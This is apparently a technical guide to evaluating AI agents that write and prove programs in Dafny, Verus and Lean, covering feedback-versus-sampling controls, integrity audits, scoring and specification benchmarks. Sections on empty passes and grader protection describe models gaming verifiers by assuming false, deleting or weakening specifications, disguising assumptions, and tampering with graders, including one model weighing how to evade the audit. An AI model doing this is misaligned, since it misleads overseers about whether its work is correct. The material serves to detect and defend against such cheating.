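If the model writes the version of `FindFirst` that lacks the second invariant, in the full loop it receives that program and a report that the no-earlier-match clause failed. The table shows what it would receive under each control.

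| Control | What the model sees next | What the difference from the full loop measures | Costs it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of generations | Only the original task | The combined value of the earlier program and its report | Longer prompts, longer reasoning and verifier time |
| Equal tokens or cost | Only the original task, until spending matches the loop's | The same value, after charging the loop for its longer prompts | Waiting time, and verifier time unless the evaluator prices it |
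| Feedback withheld | Its program and a neutral request to revise | The value of the whole report, including the fact of rejection | The cost of producing and reading reports |
| Bare verdict | Its program and the word "rejected" | The value of the details in the report | The cost of producing and reading those details |

Systems that make the same number of model calls can use very different numbers of tokens. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a system for writing C programs and specifications with a version that had only generic instructions. On 164 small programming tasks, the full system made 10.2 model calls per task and the generic version 10.8, but the full system used about 51,000 tokens per task and the generic version 26,700. The full system verified 95 programs, compared with 37 for the generic version. The similar call counts don't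 establish how much of that lead came from the extra tokens.

Matching token counts can also be unfair to the feedback loop. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens of program and report to the conversation, and the model rereads everything before each new answer. Over 15 rounds it rereads 210,000 tokens, which independent attempts don't have to do. If the provider charges a hundredth of the output price for cached input, that rereading costs the same as 2,100 tokens of new output. The loop would therefore be penalised much more heavily under an equal token budget than under an equal dollar budget, where the penalty would be small. Neither budget includes waiting time, which favours independent attempts because they can all run at once.

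Even with the error message deleted, a request for a revision reveals that the program failed if the harness sends one only after failures. The prompt should therefore state that revision requests will come whether or not the program is correct. The harness still runs the verifier without showing the result, and it can end the episode at the first accepted program because later revisions wouldn't change the score.

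The wording of the retry request can also affect results. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on competition mathematics, without a formal verifier. Models did better when the follow-up said only "Please re-answer" than when it asked them to find problems in their previous response and improve it. A no-feedback control that uses the longer request could therefore make feedback look more valuable than it is.

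A stricter control shows the model a genuine report about a different failure, so the text has the usual form and length but doesn't describe the fault. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) used this design for agents that rewrite parts of themselves, and found that other hints can replace a relevant report. The researchers planted a faulty rule in a Qwen agent and showed it failures from an unrelated category. When the edit was limited to one module, chosen with knowledge of the fault, revised agents repaired 65% of the held-out items that the rule had broken. When the agent could rewrite everything, revised agents repaired 8%. If a harness gives the model a hint about where to edit, the control arm should get the same hint.

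### AlgoVeri: deeper repair or more samples

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared repair with fresh attempts. The benchmark contains 77 classical algorithms and data-structure operations, including heapsort-style structures, red-black trees and maximum flow. Experts wrote matching specifications for each in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The model receives a description and the fixed specification, and must supply code and proof. If it fails, it revises its answer using the error messages, for up to 15 rounds in most runs. A language model then filters out accepted programs that cheat or implement the wrong algorithm. The percentages below were calculated before this filtering.

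The pass rate of Google's Gemini-3 Flash in Dafny nearly tripled over the rounds, to 55.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, stopped improving after about the third round. It averaged 21.0% in Dafny over one full chain of repairs.

To compare more rounds of repair with more independent attempts, Zhao and colleagues fixed the total number of generations and divided it in different ways, testing only GPT-OSS-120B. For example, 150 generations could be 150 independent answers or ten chains of 15 rounds. Repair did not significantly beat independent sampling in any of the three languages, and the longest chains often did worse. The comparison counts generations and ignores repair's longer prompts, so repair would probably have looked even worse if both methods had used the same number of tokens.

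Gemini has no such baseline. Its rate tripled over 15 rounds, which is consistent with any row of the first table, so the increase does not establish Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that effective self-correction is a capability of frontier models. The change in Gemini's errors is better evidence that it used the feedback. In Dafny, its syntax and type errors mostly disappeared in the first few rounds, leaving failed proofs. Independent attempts at a task would keep producing the same mix of errors, so Gemini probably used the messages to correct its syntax. Some of the shift could also have come from easier tasks dropping out as Gemini solved them.

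AlgoVeri also shows that real tasks vary widely in difficulty. With one chain of repairs in Dafny, Qwen3-235B verified 25.3% of the tasks and Devstral-2 verified 9.1%. With ten separate chains each, they verified 32.5% and 33.8%. If every task had been equally hard for each model, they would have verified about 95% and 61%. The extra chains closed the gap between the models because Qwen kept solving many of the same tasks, while Devstral's successes were spread more widely.

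These results come from particular models, all now well behind the best available, so they are no reason to assume that a new open-weight model cannot repair programs or that a new frontier model can.

### Tests in which repair beat sampling

Models older than GPT-OSS-120B have benefited from repair. *VERINA* (2025) contains 189 Lean programming tasks, and in one test the model receives correct code and a specification and must write only the proof. General models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, and specialised theorem provers had up to 64 rounds, either to revise a proof using Lean's error messages or to write a new one from scratch each time. Repair reliably did better with the same number of queries. This result doesn't fit the simple explanation that only strong models can repair their work.

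The difference may lie in how often a fresh attempt succeeds. On VERINA's proof task, general models succeeded less than 5% of the time with one attempt. Requena and colleagues found a similar pattern when they generated 50 independent Lean proofs for each of 100 competition problems with Claude Opus 4.5. Extra attempts helped on the easier problems but almost never solved the hardest ones. A loop that showed the model only its previous attempt and the errors solved more problems with fewer samples and at lower cost. Their problems resemble the last row of the table, where extra samples soon stop helping and a loop can do better by solving some tasks that sampling can't.

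A single problem can't establish that feedback helps more than extra attempts. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, repair proved one Putnam competition problem in five rounds, while ten independent attempts all failed. Even if each independent attempt had a 20% chance of success, all ten would fail about 11% of the time.

An evaluator can also combine independent attempts with repair. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) did this in *WybeCoder* for agents that write and verify imperative programs inside Lean. For a fixed maximum number of model calls, they worked out the best division between independent attempts and turns within each attempt, allowing up to 32 of each. The best division used between 6 and 16 turns per attempt, so repair helped, but beyond that point it was better to use the remaining calls for a new attempt.

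The best time to restart also depended on the harness. On one benchmark, GPT-5 working in a simple loop did better with two attempts than with one long attempt once the budget passed 22 calls. In a more elaborate harness, two attempts did better only after about 1,200 calls. That harness splits the proof into separate obligations and keeps the finished proofs when the code changes, so a long attempt can accumulate progress that a restart would lose. Testing only one very deep chain and a set of single answers would have missed the best setting in either harness.

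### Hiding the verifier's results

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed the verifier from a development loop while leaving other messages in place. In their system, FORGE, a model writes Java for a safety-critical controller. Software then extracts formal models from the Java and checks them with Dafny, Isabelle (a proof assistant) and FDR4, which analyses how parts of a system interact. The study covered controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks.

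All 15 runs with full feedback, five for each controller, produced a verified program within two or three iterations. In another 15 runs, the model received messages about compilation and model extraction but no verifier results, and none of those programs passed.

The full loop used 33 iterations in all, while the loop with hidden results used only 25. The loop with hidden results stopped as soon as every visible check passed, which took two iterations in ten of the runs and one in the other five, so those five never revised anything. The experiment shows that passing the visible checks was not enough, but it doesn't show that verifier reports would beat the same number of blind revisions. Testing that would require the harness to keep requesting revisions after the visible checks passed, until each run had used as many iterations as the full loop.

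Wei and colleagues also generated ten programs from scratch for each controller, and all 30 failed, whereas two or three iterations with feedback succeeded. This is weaker evidence for feedback than it first appears, because all ten programs for the ground robot contained the same clash with a reserved word, `clock`. One extra sentence in the prompt might have removed that error from every attempt, without a feedback loop.

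The fresh attempts may also have started under different conditions. None of the ten fresh programs for the gas-detecting robot compiled, but in the runs with hidden results, four of the five programs for the same robot passed every compilation and extraction check on the first iteration. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A baseline should use the same prompt and starting files as the first iteration of the loop.

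### Feedback that improves new proposals

Feedback can also help a model that starts from scratch. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) asked models to design mimetic operators, formulas that approximate derivatives while preserving properties such as conservation. The model proposes the structure of an operator, a conventional program calculates its coefficients, and a numerical verifier accepts or rejects the result. The task involves no program verification, but it allows a useful comparison between two uses of feedback.

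Each model condition produced 120 proposals. The verifier accepted 16.7% when the model had no archive of earlier proposals, 26.7% when the archive showed only their structure, and 55.0% when it also included full measurements of their performance. The verifier accepted 53.3% with another feedback package, called an illumination archive. Random proposals passed 13.3% of the time, while a search based on expert knowledge reached 50.0%.

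Each proposal was 3.3 times as likely to pass with full measurements as with no archive. Full measurements also made the prompts longer, so the benefit per token was smaller. The model produced 85.1 accepted proposals per million tokens with full measurements and 37.9 with no archive, a ratio of about 2.2.

The study also randomly offered the chance to repair a failed proposal. After a failure, the verifier accepted 20 of 42 repaired proposals (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%). The samples are small, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 18 percentage points in favour of fresh proposals to 22 in favour of repaired ones. There is no sign that repair caused the improvement from feedback, but the test could have missed a moderate effect.

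Repair may have added so little because changing one part of a failed proposal would rarely fix it. Of 638 proposals that had no valid coefficients and an identifiable cause, 637 violated conditions that link the whole construction together. A model that has seen many measured proposals can learn which kinds of structure work and start with a better one. In `FindFirst`, by contrast, one added line supplies the missing invariant without affecting the rest.

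De Curtò and de Zarzà caution that their comparison of archives is "not fully causal", because they assigned models to roles using schedules generated separately for each condition. Some of the difference between conditions could therefore come from which models filled which roles.

### Why the same loop can help or hurt

Some of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from what the reports contain. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested the effect of that content on 50 small text games, in which a model must write a short plan of commands. Each model had at most four calls per game. The table shows how many games each model won with each kind of feedback after an invalid command.

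| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, with valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, with valid alternatives, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Valid alternatives accounted for most of the gain, and their format made almost no difference. Extra calls did not produce the same gain. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won four with the original error message, whether it had four, six or eight calls, and 11 or 12 with alternatives.

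A Dafny report locates the failed claim but rarely supplies the missing invariant, so it is closer to the second row of that table. A model that can work out the invariant from the failed claim may gain a lot from the report, while a model that can't may gain little more than it would from a pass/fail verdict. This could explain why two models respond differently to identical messages. Ray and Goyal's games don't test this explanation, though, because a list of legal commands reveals much more of the solution than a verifier can.

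Keeping the failed program in the context can also do harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that call software tools and found that they tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail. When the researchers put a different failed call in the transcript, most of the effect disappeared. The models seem to have been copying text from their context, even though it was marked as wrong. A similar tendency might explain why GPT-OSS-120B's longest repair chains did worse than fresh samples, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test for it.

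Whether feedback appears to help can also depend on how success is measured. Wang and colleagues removed the step that diagnoses each verifier failure and sent every failed program to a general rewrite of code and specification. On 70 function-level tasks, the number of programs that verified fell only from 61 to 58, but the number that also had a specification with meaningful content from the task fell from 56 to 9. An agent that writes its own specification can respond to a failed proof by weakening the specification, and the pass rate then doesn't show most of the benefit of good feedback. A fixed specification and an integrity audit prevent the agent from doing this.

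*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) applies the same matched comparison to automated searches for better harnesses, where gains from extra attempts can also be mistaken for gains from better design.

### A comparison on 200 Dafny tasks

An evaluator can test whether feedback helps more than extra attempts by making only a few changes to the configuration sheet for 200 Dafny tasks. The evaluator runs four arms: the full loop, independent attempts, neutral requests to revise, and bare verdicts. Each arm uses the same model, starting file, verifier limits and $5 cap per task, so the four cost at most $4,000. If that is too much, the full loop and independent attempts are the most important to keep, because comparing them shows whether the loop is worth running at all.

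Every arm should stop at the first program that passes both the verifier and the audit. The harness should record the generations, tokens and dollars used up to that point, so that one set of runs is enough to compare the arms on all three measures. The model's sampling settings must allow its answers to vary. Otherwise, 15 independent attempts would be no better than one, and the baseline would be too low for a fair comparison.

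Since the arms share their tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. Suppose the loop solves 120 tasks and independent attempts solve 100, with 90 solved by both. Then the loop alone solves 30 and independent attempts alone solve 10. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about two of every thousand comparisons. The 10 tasks that only independent attempts solve are also worth examining, because a loop that restarts after about 10 turns might solve them too.

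## Preventing passes that prove nothing

A comparison between methods means little if some of the passes it counts prove nothing. A verifier checks code against the specification in the same file and treats any assumption in that file as true. An agent can therefore get the verifier to accept a version of `FindFirst` that never searches the array.

### Three kinds of empty pass

The agent can assume an obligation instead of proving it. If the body of `FindFirst` begins with `assume false;`, Dafny accepts any code after it, because every claim follows from a false assumption. The three `ensures` lines are still there, so the file looks like a solution to the original task.

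The agent can also alter the specification. If it deletes the no-earlier-match clause, the body `pos := a.Length;` passes, as noted earlier. If it adds the precondition `requires a.Length == 0`, the body `pos := 0;` passes, because the method now has to work only for empty arrays. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that altering the specification was the most common way for models, especially smaller ones, to cheat when writing Verus proofs. In one example, a model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which turned every postcondition into a precondition.

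Finally, the specification can be intact but too weak. If the evaluator's own version of the task had only the bounds clause, `pos := 0;` would satisfy it for every array. In the extreme case, as *VerusEval* (2026) points out, any program satisfies a specification whose precondition is never true or whose postcondition is always true. Zhao and colleagues found a weak specification in the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues. The task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of an array, but the Dafny and Verus versions require only an answer between zero and the length of the array, so a program that returns 0 passes. The Lean version requires the correct answer, so a model could look much worse at Lean on this task just because the Lean specification is stronger.

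An evaluator can detect an added assumption or an altered specification by comparing the submission with the original task. This comparison cannot reveal a specification that was already weak in the original task, because the agent did not change it.

### The integrity audit

Ma and colleagues run an integrity audit on every submission, and its verdict overrides the verifier's. The audit consists of a specification check and a proof check.

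The specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. It covers the preconditions, postconditions, termination measures, method signatures and the types they use. Because it compares parsed clauses instead of raw text, an agent can change the formatting or reorder independent clauses without failing. The submission fails if the agent weakens, strengthens, drops or adds any clause. The check allows assertions inside the method body because the verifier has to prove them.

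The proof check looks for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. These include unchecked assumptions, axioms, lemmas with no proof, and directives that exclude part of the program from verification. The check ignores comments and text strings, and it allows any such construct that the task's author put in the original file.

The specification check is more reliable than the proof check because it compares the submission with a known correct answer. The proof check can find only the constructs on its list, and an agent can disguise them. *TLA-Verus* (2026) gives examples of disguises that its checker rejects, such as importing Verus's `admit` command under another name or hiding `assume(false)` inside a macro.

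Proof assistants allow a stronger check because they can list every axiom a finished theorem depends on. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes a harness for Rocq and Lean that compares this list with a set of permitted axioms from the standard library. An unproved claim appears in the list no matter what the agent calls it. The harness also forbids extra imports, which could redefine the terms in the theorem.

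Even a proof with no forbidden axioms may be about the wrong code. In Lean, the attribute `implemented_by` can make the compiled program run different code from the code in the proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whole Lean repositories, uses fixed rules and a language-model judge to look for such tricks. To guard against altered specifications, it allows the agent to write only in marked regions, which the grader inserts into a fresh copy of the benchmark. This discards any change elsewhere, so the agent's proof has to work for the original specification.

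Ma and colleagues logged an episode that shows why the audit has to override the verifier. A model that was supposed to restore proof annotations submitted an essentially empty program, and Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove. The audit rejected the program and listed the missing parts. On its next turn, the model restored them, added the necessary invariant and verified the real program.

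### How the score ranks attempts

Ma and colleagues' training score combines the audit with the share of proved obligations. If the harness counted obligations in the submitted program, an agent could raise its share by adding easy ones, such as the loop invariant `true`. The harness therefore counts the obligations in the original task before the episode starts and uses those counts throughout.

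For each category of obligation, let *N* be the original count and *e* the number of failures that the verifier reports. The category's score is

r = max(0, N − e) / N

The obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these scores over the categories that the task contains:

Ω = Σ(w × r) / Σw

When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety obligations 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. When it only restores annotations, invariants have a weight of 1, postconditions 0.5 and everything else 0.25.

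Suppose `FindFirst` originally has three postconditions and two safety obligations, and the agent's program leaves one postcondition unproved. The postcondition score is 2/3 and the safety score is 1, so Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.78.

The full score adds a bonus and two penalties. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise:

s = Ω − 1 × [specification altered] − 3 × [proof check failed] + 2 × [verified and audit passed]

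In the printed formula, the bonus depends only on the proof check, but the text and the logged episodes show that a program with an altered specification also loses it. With the counts above, the scores for `FindFirst` would be as follows.

| Submission | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code with both invariants | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Correct code with the second invariant missing | 0.78 | 0.78 |
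| No-earlier-match clause deleted, and the program verifies | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Nothing submitted | Fixed penalty | −1.5 |
| `assume false;` added, and the program verifies | 1 − 3 | −2 |

A full proof therefore scores higher than an honest partial one, which scores higher than an altered specification or an assumed proof. In one logged episode, the task required a number that did not exist, and the model used an unchecked assumption to get past this. The verifier reported every obligation as proved, but the harness applied both penalties and gave the program −3. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would escape the check. Ma and colleagues cite this behaviour as their reason for ranking an assumed proof below no submission.

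The ranking has a small flaw. A program with an altered specification can score 0, as in the table, which is the same score as a program that proves nothing but leaves the specification unaltered. A penalty slightly above 1 for altering the specification would separate them.

An evaluator who needs only a pass rate can ignore the score and count a program as passing only if both the verifier and the audit accept it. The score is useful for measuring partial progress, because without the score, deleting a difficult clause would look like proving it.

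### Specifications that let trivial programs through

Weak specifications can also make a model appear to improve. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model on Dafny versions of programming problems, using the verifier's results as the reward. The average reward on validation tasks, which included partial credit for programs that compiled, rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then examined the model's answers to five of those tasks and found two ways a specification had made a task too easy.

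In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`. The model returned 0, which verified but did not solve the problem.

In a task about the area of a farm, the postcondition required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function whose formula was in the file. The model called the function and returned its value. Unlike the cowbell program, this one returns the specified answer for every valid input. A user might be happy with it, but the pass is not evidence that the model can work out an algorithm.

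These cases therefore need different remedies. Cowbell Packing needs a stronger postcondition. In the farm task, the author could declare the helper `ghost` so that only specifications and proofs can use it, as Zhao and colleagues do in their Dafny specifications. An agent could still copy the farm formula into its code, so a task this simple would remain a poor test of algorithm design.

Five tasks are too few to show how common these problems were. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 tasks for faithfulness, leaked solutions and difficulty, and kept 1,149. In a new training run on the filtered tasks, the best held-out reward was 0.247. The tasks and the prompt format had both changed, so the difference between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure how much of the original improvement was empty.

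The specification can also be missing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny before translating them into Python. On the HumanEval tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The model was following the example in the original system's prompt, which had no postcondition either. Dafny had proved properties such as termination for these programs, but not that they returned the right answer.

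Before an evaluation starts, it is worth submitting a few trivial programs to every task, such as one that returns zero and one that returns its input unchanged. Any task that accepts one of them needs a closer look.

### Checking for the requested algorithm

A specification can describe the right answer completely and still leave out something the task asks for. Suppose the array is sorted and the task asks for a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range to search. The simple loop in `FindFirst` will still pass because the postconditions describe only the result, even though the loop is much slower on a large array.

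Zhao and colleagues use AlgoVeri's language-model filter to catch such cases. The model reads each verified program alongside the task description, writes an analysis and answers yes or no. The table shows how many of the 77 tasks were left after each stage.

| Model and language | Verified | Verified and accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash, Dafny | 43 (55.84%) | 31 (40.26%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Dafny | 38 (49.35%) | 33 (42.86%) |
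| Gemini-3 Flash, Verus | 20 (25.97%) | 19 (24.68%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Lean | 18 (23.38%) | 9 (11.69%) |
| Qwen3-235B, Dafny, ten chains | 25 (32.47%) | 23 (29.87%) |
| Devstral-2, Dafny, ten chains | 26 (33.77%) | 14 (18.18%) |

The filter changes which model looks better. In Dafny, Gemini verified five more tasks than GPT-5.3 Codex but had two fewer left after the judge's review. Two tasks are too few to establish that GPT-5.3 Codex is better, especially since it had eight rounds and Gemini had fifteen. The change is larger for the open-weight models. With ten repair chains each, Devstral-2 appeared to have caught up with Qwen3-235B, with 26 verified programs to Qwen's 25, but the judge rejected 12 of Devstral-2's programs and two of Qwen's.

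The judge rejects some programs for cheating, for example by assuming a contradiction or using `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It rejects others for implementing a simpler algorithm than the task requested. For example, a program might implement union-find, a data structure that tracks which items belong to the same group, without the step that makes later searches faster. Such a program has a genuine proof and returns correct answers. The published table combines both kinds of rejection, so we can't tell how many of Gemini's 12 rejected programs were rejected for cheating.

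An evaluator should record the two reasons separately. The proof check can find most assumptions and placeholders without a judge. Whether a simpler algorithm counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Zhao and colleagues want to know whether models can verify particular textbook algorithms, so they reject simpler substitutes. Ye and colleagues let agents replace a difficult reference algorithm with a simpler one that meets the same specifications, because choosing code that is easy to prove is part of the skill they test. If speed is the concern, a timed run on a large input tests it more directly than a judge's opinion. The verified contest programs that ran out of time or memory in Breen and colleagues' study would have failed such a test.

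### The judge's own errors

A judge can reject good programs and accept bad ones, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often theirs does either. Even modest error rates would change the result. Let *V* be the number of verified programs, *A* the number the judge accepts, *f* the share of good programs it wrongly rejects and *m* the share of bad programs it misses. The estimated number of good programs is

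(A − m × V) / (1 − f − m)

For Gemini in Dafny, *V* is 43 and *A* is 31. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good programs and accepts 20% of bad ones, about 32 programs are good, or 42% of the tasks. If it wrongly rejects 20% of good programs and accepts 5% of bad ones, about 38 are good, or half the tasks. The published 40.26% would be slightly too low in the first case and about 10 percentage points too low in the second.

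The wording of a judge's prompt can push its errors in one direction. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which studies agents that cheat on ordinary tests, tells its judge to answer "cheating" whenever it is unsure. That makes sense for finding suspicious cases to review, but a score based directly on those answers would penalise honest agents.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives a method for measuring both kinds of error, though in judges that read records of an agent's actions, not proofs. The method uses pairs of records that differ only in one planted fault, such as a claim about an action the agent never took. The judge's detection rate is the share of faulty records it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of matching controls it rejects. A missing answer counts as an error in both cases, so the judge cannot improve its figures by skipping difficult records.

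For AlgoVeri, each pair could contain two verified programs for the same task, one using the requested algorithm and one using a simpler alternative. A few dozen pairs would give rough estimates of *f* and *m*. People should also review the judge's decisions on the real submissions. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), which evaluated agents that write software for solving logic problems, manually reviewed every run that its language-model checks had labelled as cheating and a sample of the others. Gemini's 12 rejected Dafny programs are few enough to review in full.

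### Protecting the grader

The audit is useful only if the agent cannot tamper with the software that runs the audit. An agent with command-line access could replace the Dafny verifier with a script that always prints a success message, or change the file where the grader stores its result.

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tried such attacks on their own graders for long software projects. Their tasks use ordinary tests, but a grader that runs a verifier has the same weaknesses. In one attack, the submission left a background process running that changed the result file to show a pass. In another, the submission included a fake test runner that reported every test as successful. A third read the expected outputs from the disk and passed 62 of 133 cases.

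Their final setup blocks these attacks. The grader runs in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files, and rebuilds the program from the agent's source code instead of using compiled files the agent left behind. The agent's code runs under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the result file. The grader stops all the agent's processes before it calculates the score.

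The configuration sheet for the 200 Dafny tasks already puts final grading on a clean machine. That machine should receive only the submitted source file and run a fresh installation of the verifier. The grader should also confirm that the file contains the required method and that the verifier checked it, because otherwise an empty file could pass with nothing to check. Zeng and colleagues apply a similar rule to tests, giving zero if the build fails or fewer cases run than expected.

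### False alarms and published counts

Every added check can also reject legitimate work. Vempaty and colleagues use a quick check that requires at least one postcondition to mention a function or predicate from a separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted HumanEval programs pass it. The check would reject `FindFirst`, because its three clauses state the requirements directly, but would accept a method whose postcondition mentioned a predicate that was always true. Because of these two problems, which Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge, the 1.9% does not estimate the share of programs with a meaningful specification.

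Ma and colleagues' audit can also be stricter than necessary. It rejects a stronger postcondition, even though proving one would establish more than the task required. When the model is supposed to restore only annotations, the audit also rejects any change to the code. In one case, a model failed because it rewrote a `for` loop as a `while` loop. Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model's size, but some of those failures may have been harmless changes like this one. Such failures matter less when the agent can run the audit itself, because it can undo the change and try again.

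Some assumptions are normal in verified software, since a program may rely on a library or operating system that nobody has verified. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) grades Verus programs by how much they leave unproved. The grades range from nothing, to a small isolated helper, to most of the operations that change data. For agents working on real projects, this grade is more informative than a rule that fails every program with an assumption.

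Before using a check, evaluators can test whether it accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. When Zeng and colleagues added a check to stop an attack, they ran it on the attack and on the reference solutions, which had to keep passing. *Veritas* (2026) examined the ordinary graders for 82 tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam and found that 27 made at least one of these errors. The researchers confirmed each case by running the misgraded answer through the real grader.

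Because no check is perfect, evaluators should publish the number of successes before and after the audit, with the reasons for each rejection. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) does this in a study where one model writes a formal rule for eligibility in a clinical trial and another writes code from its own reading of the criteria. In one configuration, the rate of genuine agreement was 14.3% before the audit and 13.2% after it. The difference was one program that simply called the first model's rule. Because the study reports both percentages and describes the program, readers can decide whether the program should count.

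If an agent can run the audit during an episode, it might get an altered program past the verifier, see the audit reject it and then write a genuine proof. The harness should therefore record every program that the verifier accepts, even if the episode continues. The count before the audit is then the number of tasks with at least one accepted program, and the count after the audit is the number with at least one program that also passed the audit.

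Suppose the verifier accepted at least one program on 150 of the 200 Dafny tasks. On eight of those tasks, every accepted program had an altered specification, and on another five, every accepted program contained an unproved assumption. The count after the audit would be 137. If a judge then flagged 12 of these for using the wrong algorithm, and a human reviewer agreed about nine, the final count would be 128. A reader who doesn't care which algorithm the agent used could use 137 instead.

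## Scoring the specifications that an agent writes

When the agent writes the specification itself, the evaluator has to check whether the formal statement matches a description in ordinary language, because the integrity audit has no original specification to compare it with.

### What makes a specification faithful

A specification is faithful if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the task description allows. Agarwal and colleagues make this precise by treating the description and the specification as two sets of input-output pairs. Let *T* contain every pair (*x*, *y*) in which *x* is a valid input according to the description and *y* is a correct output for it. Let *S* contain every pair that the formal specification accepts. The specification is faithful if

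S = T

S and T are equal when each contains the other. The specification is sound if S ⊆ T, meaning everything it accepts is correct, and complete if T ⊆ S, meaning it accepts everything that is correct.

Soundness and completeness apply to both the precondition and the postcondition. A precondition is sound if it accepts only valid inputs, and complete if it accepts all of them. A postcondition is sound if, for every valid input, it accepts only correct outputs, and complete if it accepts all of them. If all four conditions hold, the specification accepts an input-output pair exactly when the input is valid and the output is correct for that input.

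An unsound postcondition can let a wrong program verify, and an incomplete one can make a correct program fail. The consequences are reversed for preconditions. An incomplete precondition excludes valid inputs, so the verifier never checks the program on them and a wrong program can pass, as when the clause `requires a.Length == 0` made `FindFirst` trivial. An unsound precondition admits invalid inputs, so a correct program can fail because its proof needs a fact that the precondition doesn't guarantee, such as that an array is sorted.

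### One faulty specification for each kind of test

Nobody can list *T* in full for a realistic task, so evaluators test a sample of cases, with a separate group of cases for each of the four conditions. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the groups with a binary-search task, in which a program receives a sorted array and a number and must return the number's first position in the array, or −1 if it is absent.

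| Test group | Faulty specification | Case that exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition completeness: valid inputs to accept | Requires each element to be larger than the one before | It rejects [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], which is sorted but repeats 20 |
| Precondition soundness: invalid inputs to reject | Checks only the array's length | It accepts [3, 2, 3], which is not sorted |
| Postcondition completeness: correct outputs to accept | Requires the answer to be a position in the array | It rejects −1 when the number is 24 and the array is [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
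| Postcondition soundness: wrong outputs to reject | Requires only that the element at the answer equals the number | It accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first appears at position 1 |

A test set of only valid inputs and correct outputs, however large, could not reveal the flaw in the second or fourth specification. A specification that accepts everything passes both completeness groups, and one that rejects everything passes both soundness groups.

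### How Verus-SpecGym works

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, on these four groups. It contains 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and agents attempt them in an environment called Verus-SpecGym.

The agent receives the contest problem and a Rust file that fixes the input and output types. It fills in two functions, `pre_spec` for the precondition and `post_spec` for the postcondition. It can use a shell, edit files and run Verus. It can also run a command that checks its draft against three sample cases, all from the completeness groups. The agent can therefore find out that a draft is too strict, but it sees no examples of what the specification should reject. It has $2.50 and 75 minutes for each task.

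The hidden tests come from the official contest tests and from "hacks", which are inputs that competitors devise to break one another's programs. The official tests pair valid inputs with correct outputs, so they go in the completeness groups. Most soundness tests come from hacks. If Codeforces rejects a hack as an invalid input, the hack becomes a precondition soundness test. If the input is valid, it becomes a precondition completeness test, and the attacked program's output provides a postcondition test, which goes in the soundness group if the output is wrong and the completeness group if it is correct.

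Hacks are useful because they contain mistakes that real programs made on inputs people chose to be difficult. On average, a task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs. The researchers discarded hacks with malformed text, such as a word where a number should be, because a parser would reject them before the specification ran.

The tests also had to be translated from plain text into Rust values. For each task, a model wrote a parser to do this and a printer to reverse it. The researchers kept the pair only if it reproduced the original text of every retained test exactly. Without this check, a faulty parser could have made the grader test the wrong case.

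To grade a test, the evaluator inserts the test's values into the submitted file and uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects them. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. For example, a `forall` over array positions becomes a loop. For the last specification in the table, the compiled code would find 20 at position 3 and return true. The evaluator would record a failure because the specification should have rejected that answer. A specification passes only if it gives the correct result on every test in all four groups.

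### Results from May 2026

The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each proprietary model passed, first counting only the completeness tests and then all the tests.

| Model | Completeness tests only | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1pro | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| gpt5.3-codex | 76.6 | 57.8 |
| opus4.6 | 58.7 | 51.1 |

Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5% on all tests. Newer models have since replaced all six, so these scores no longer show what the best agents can do.

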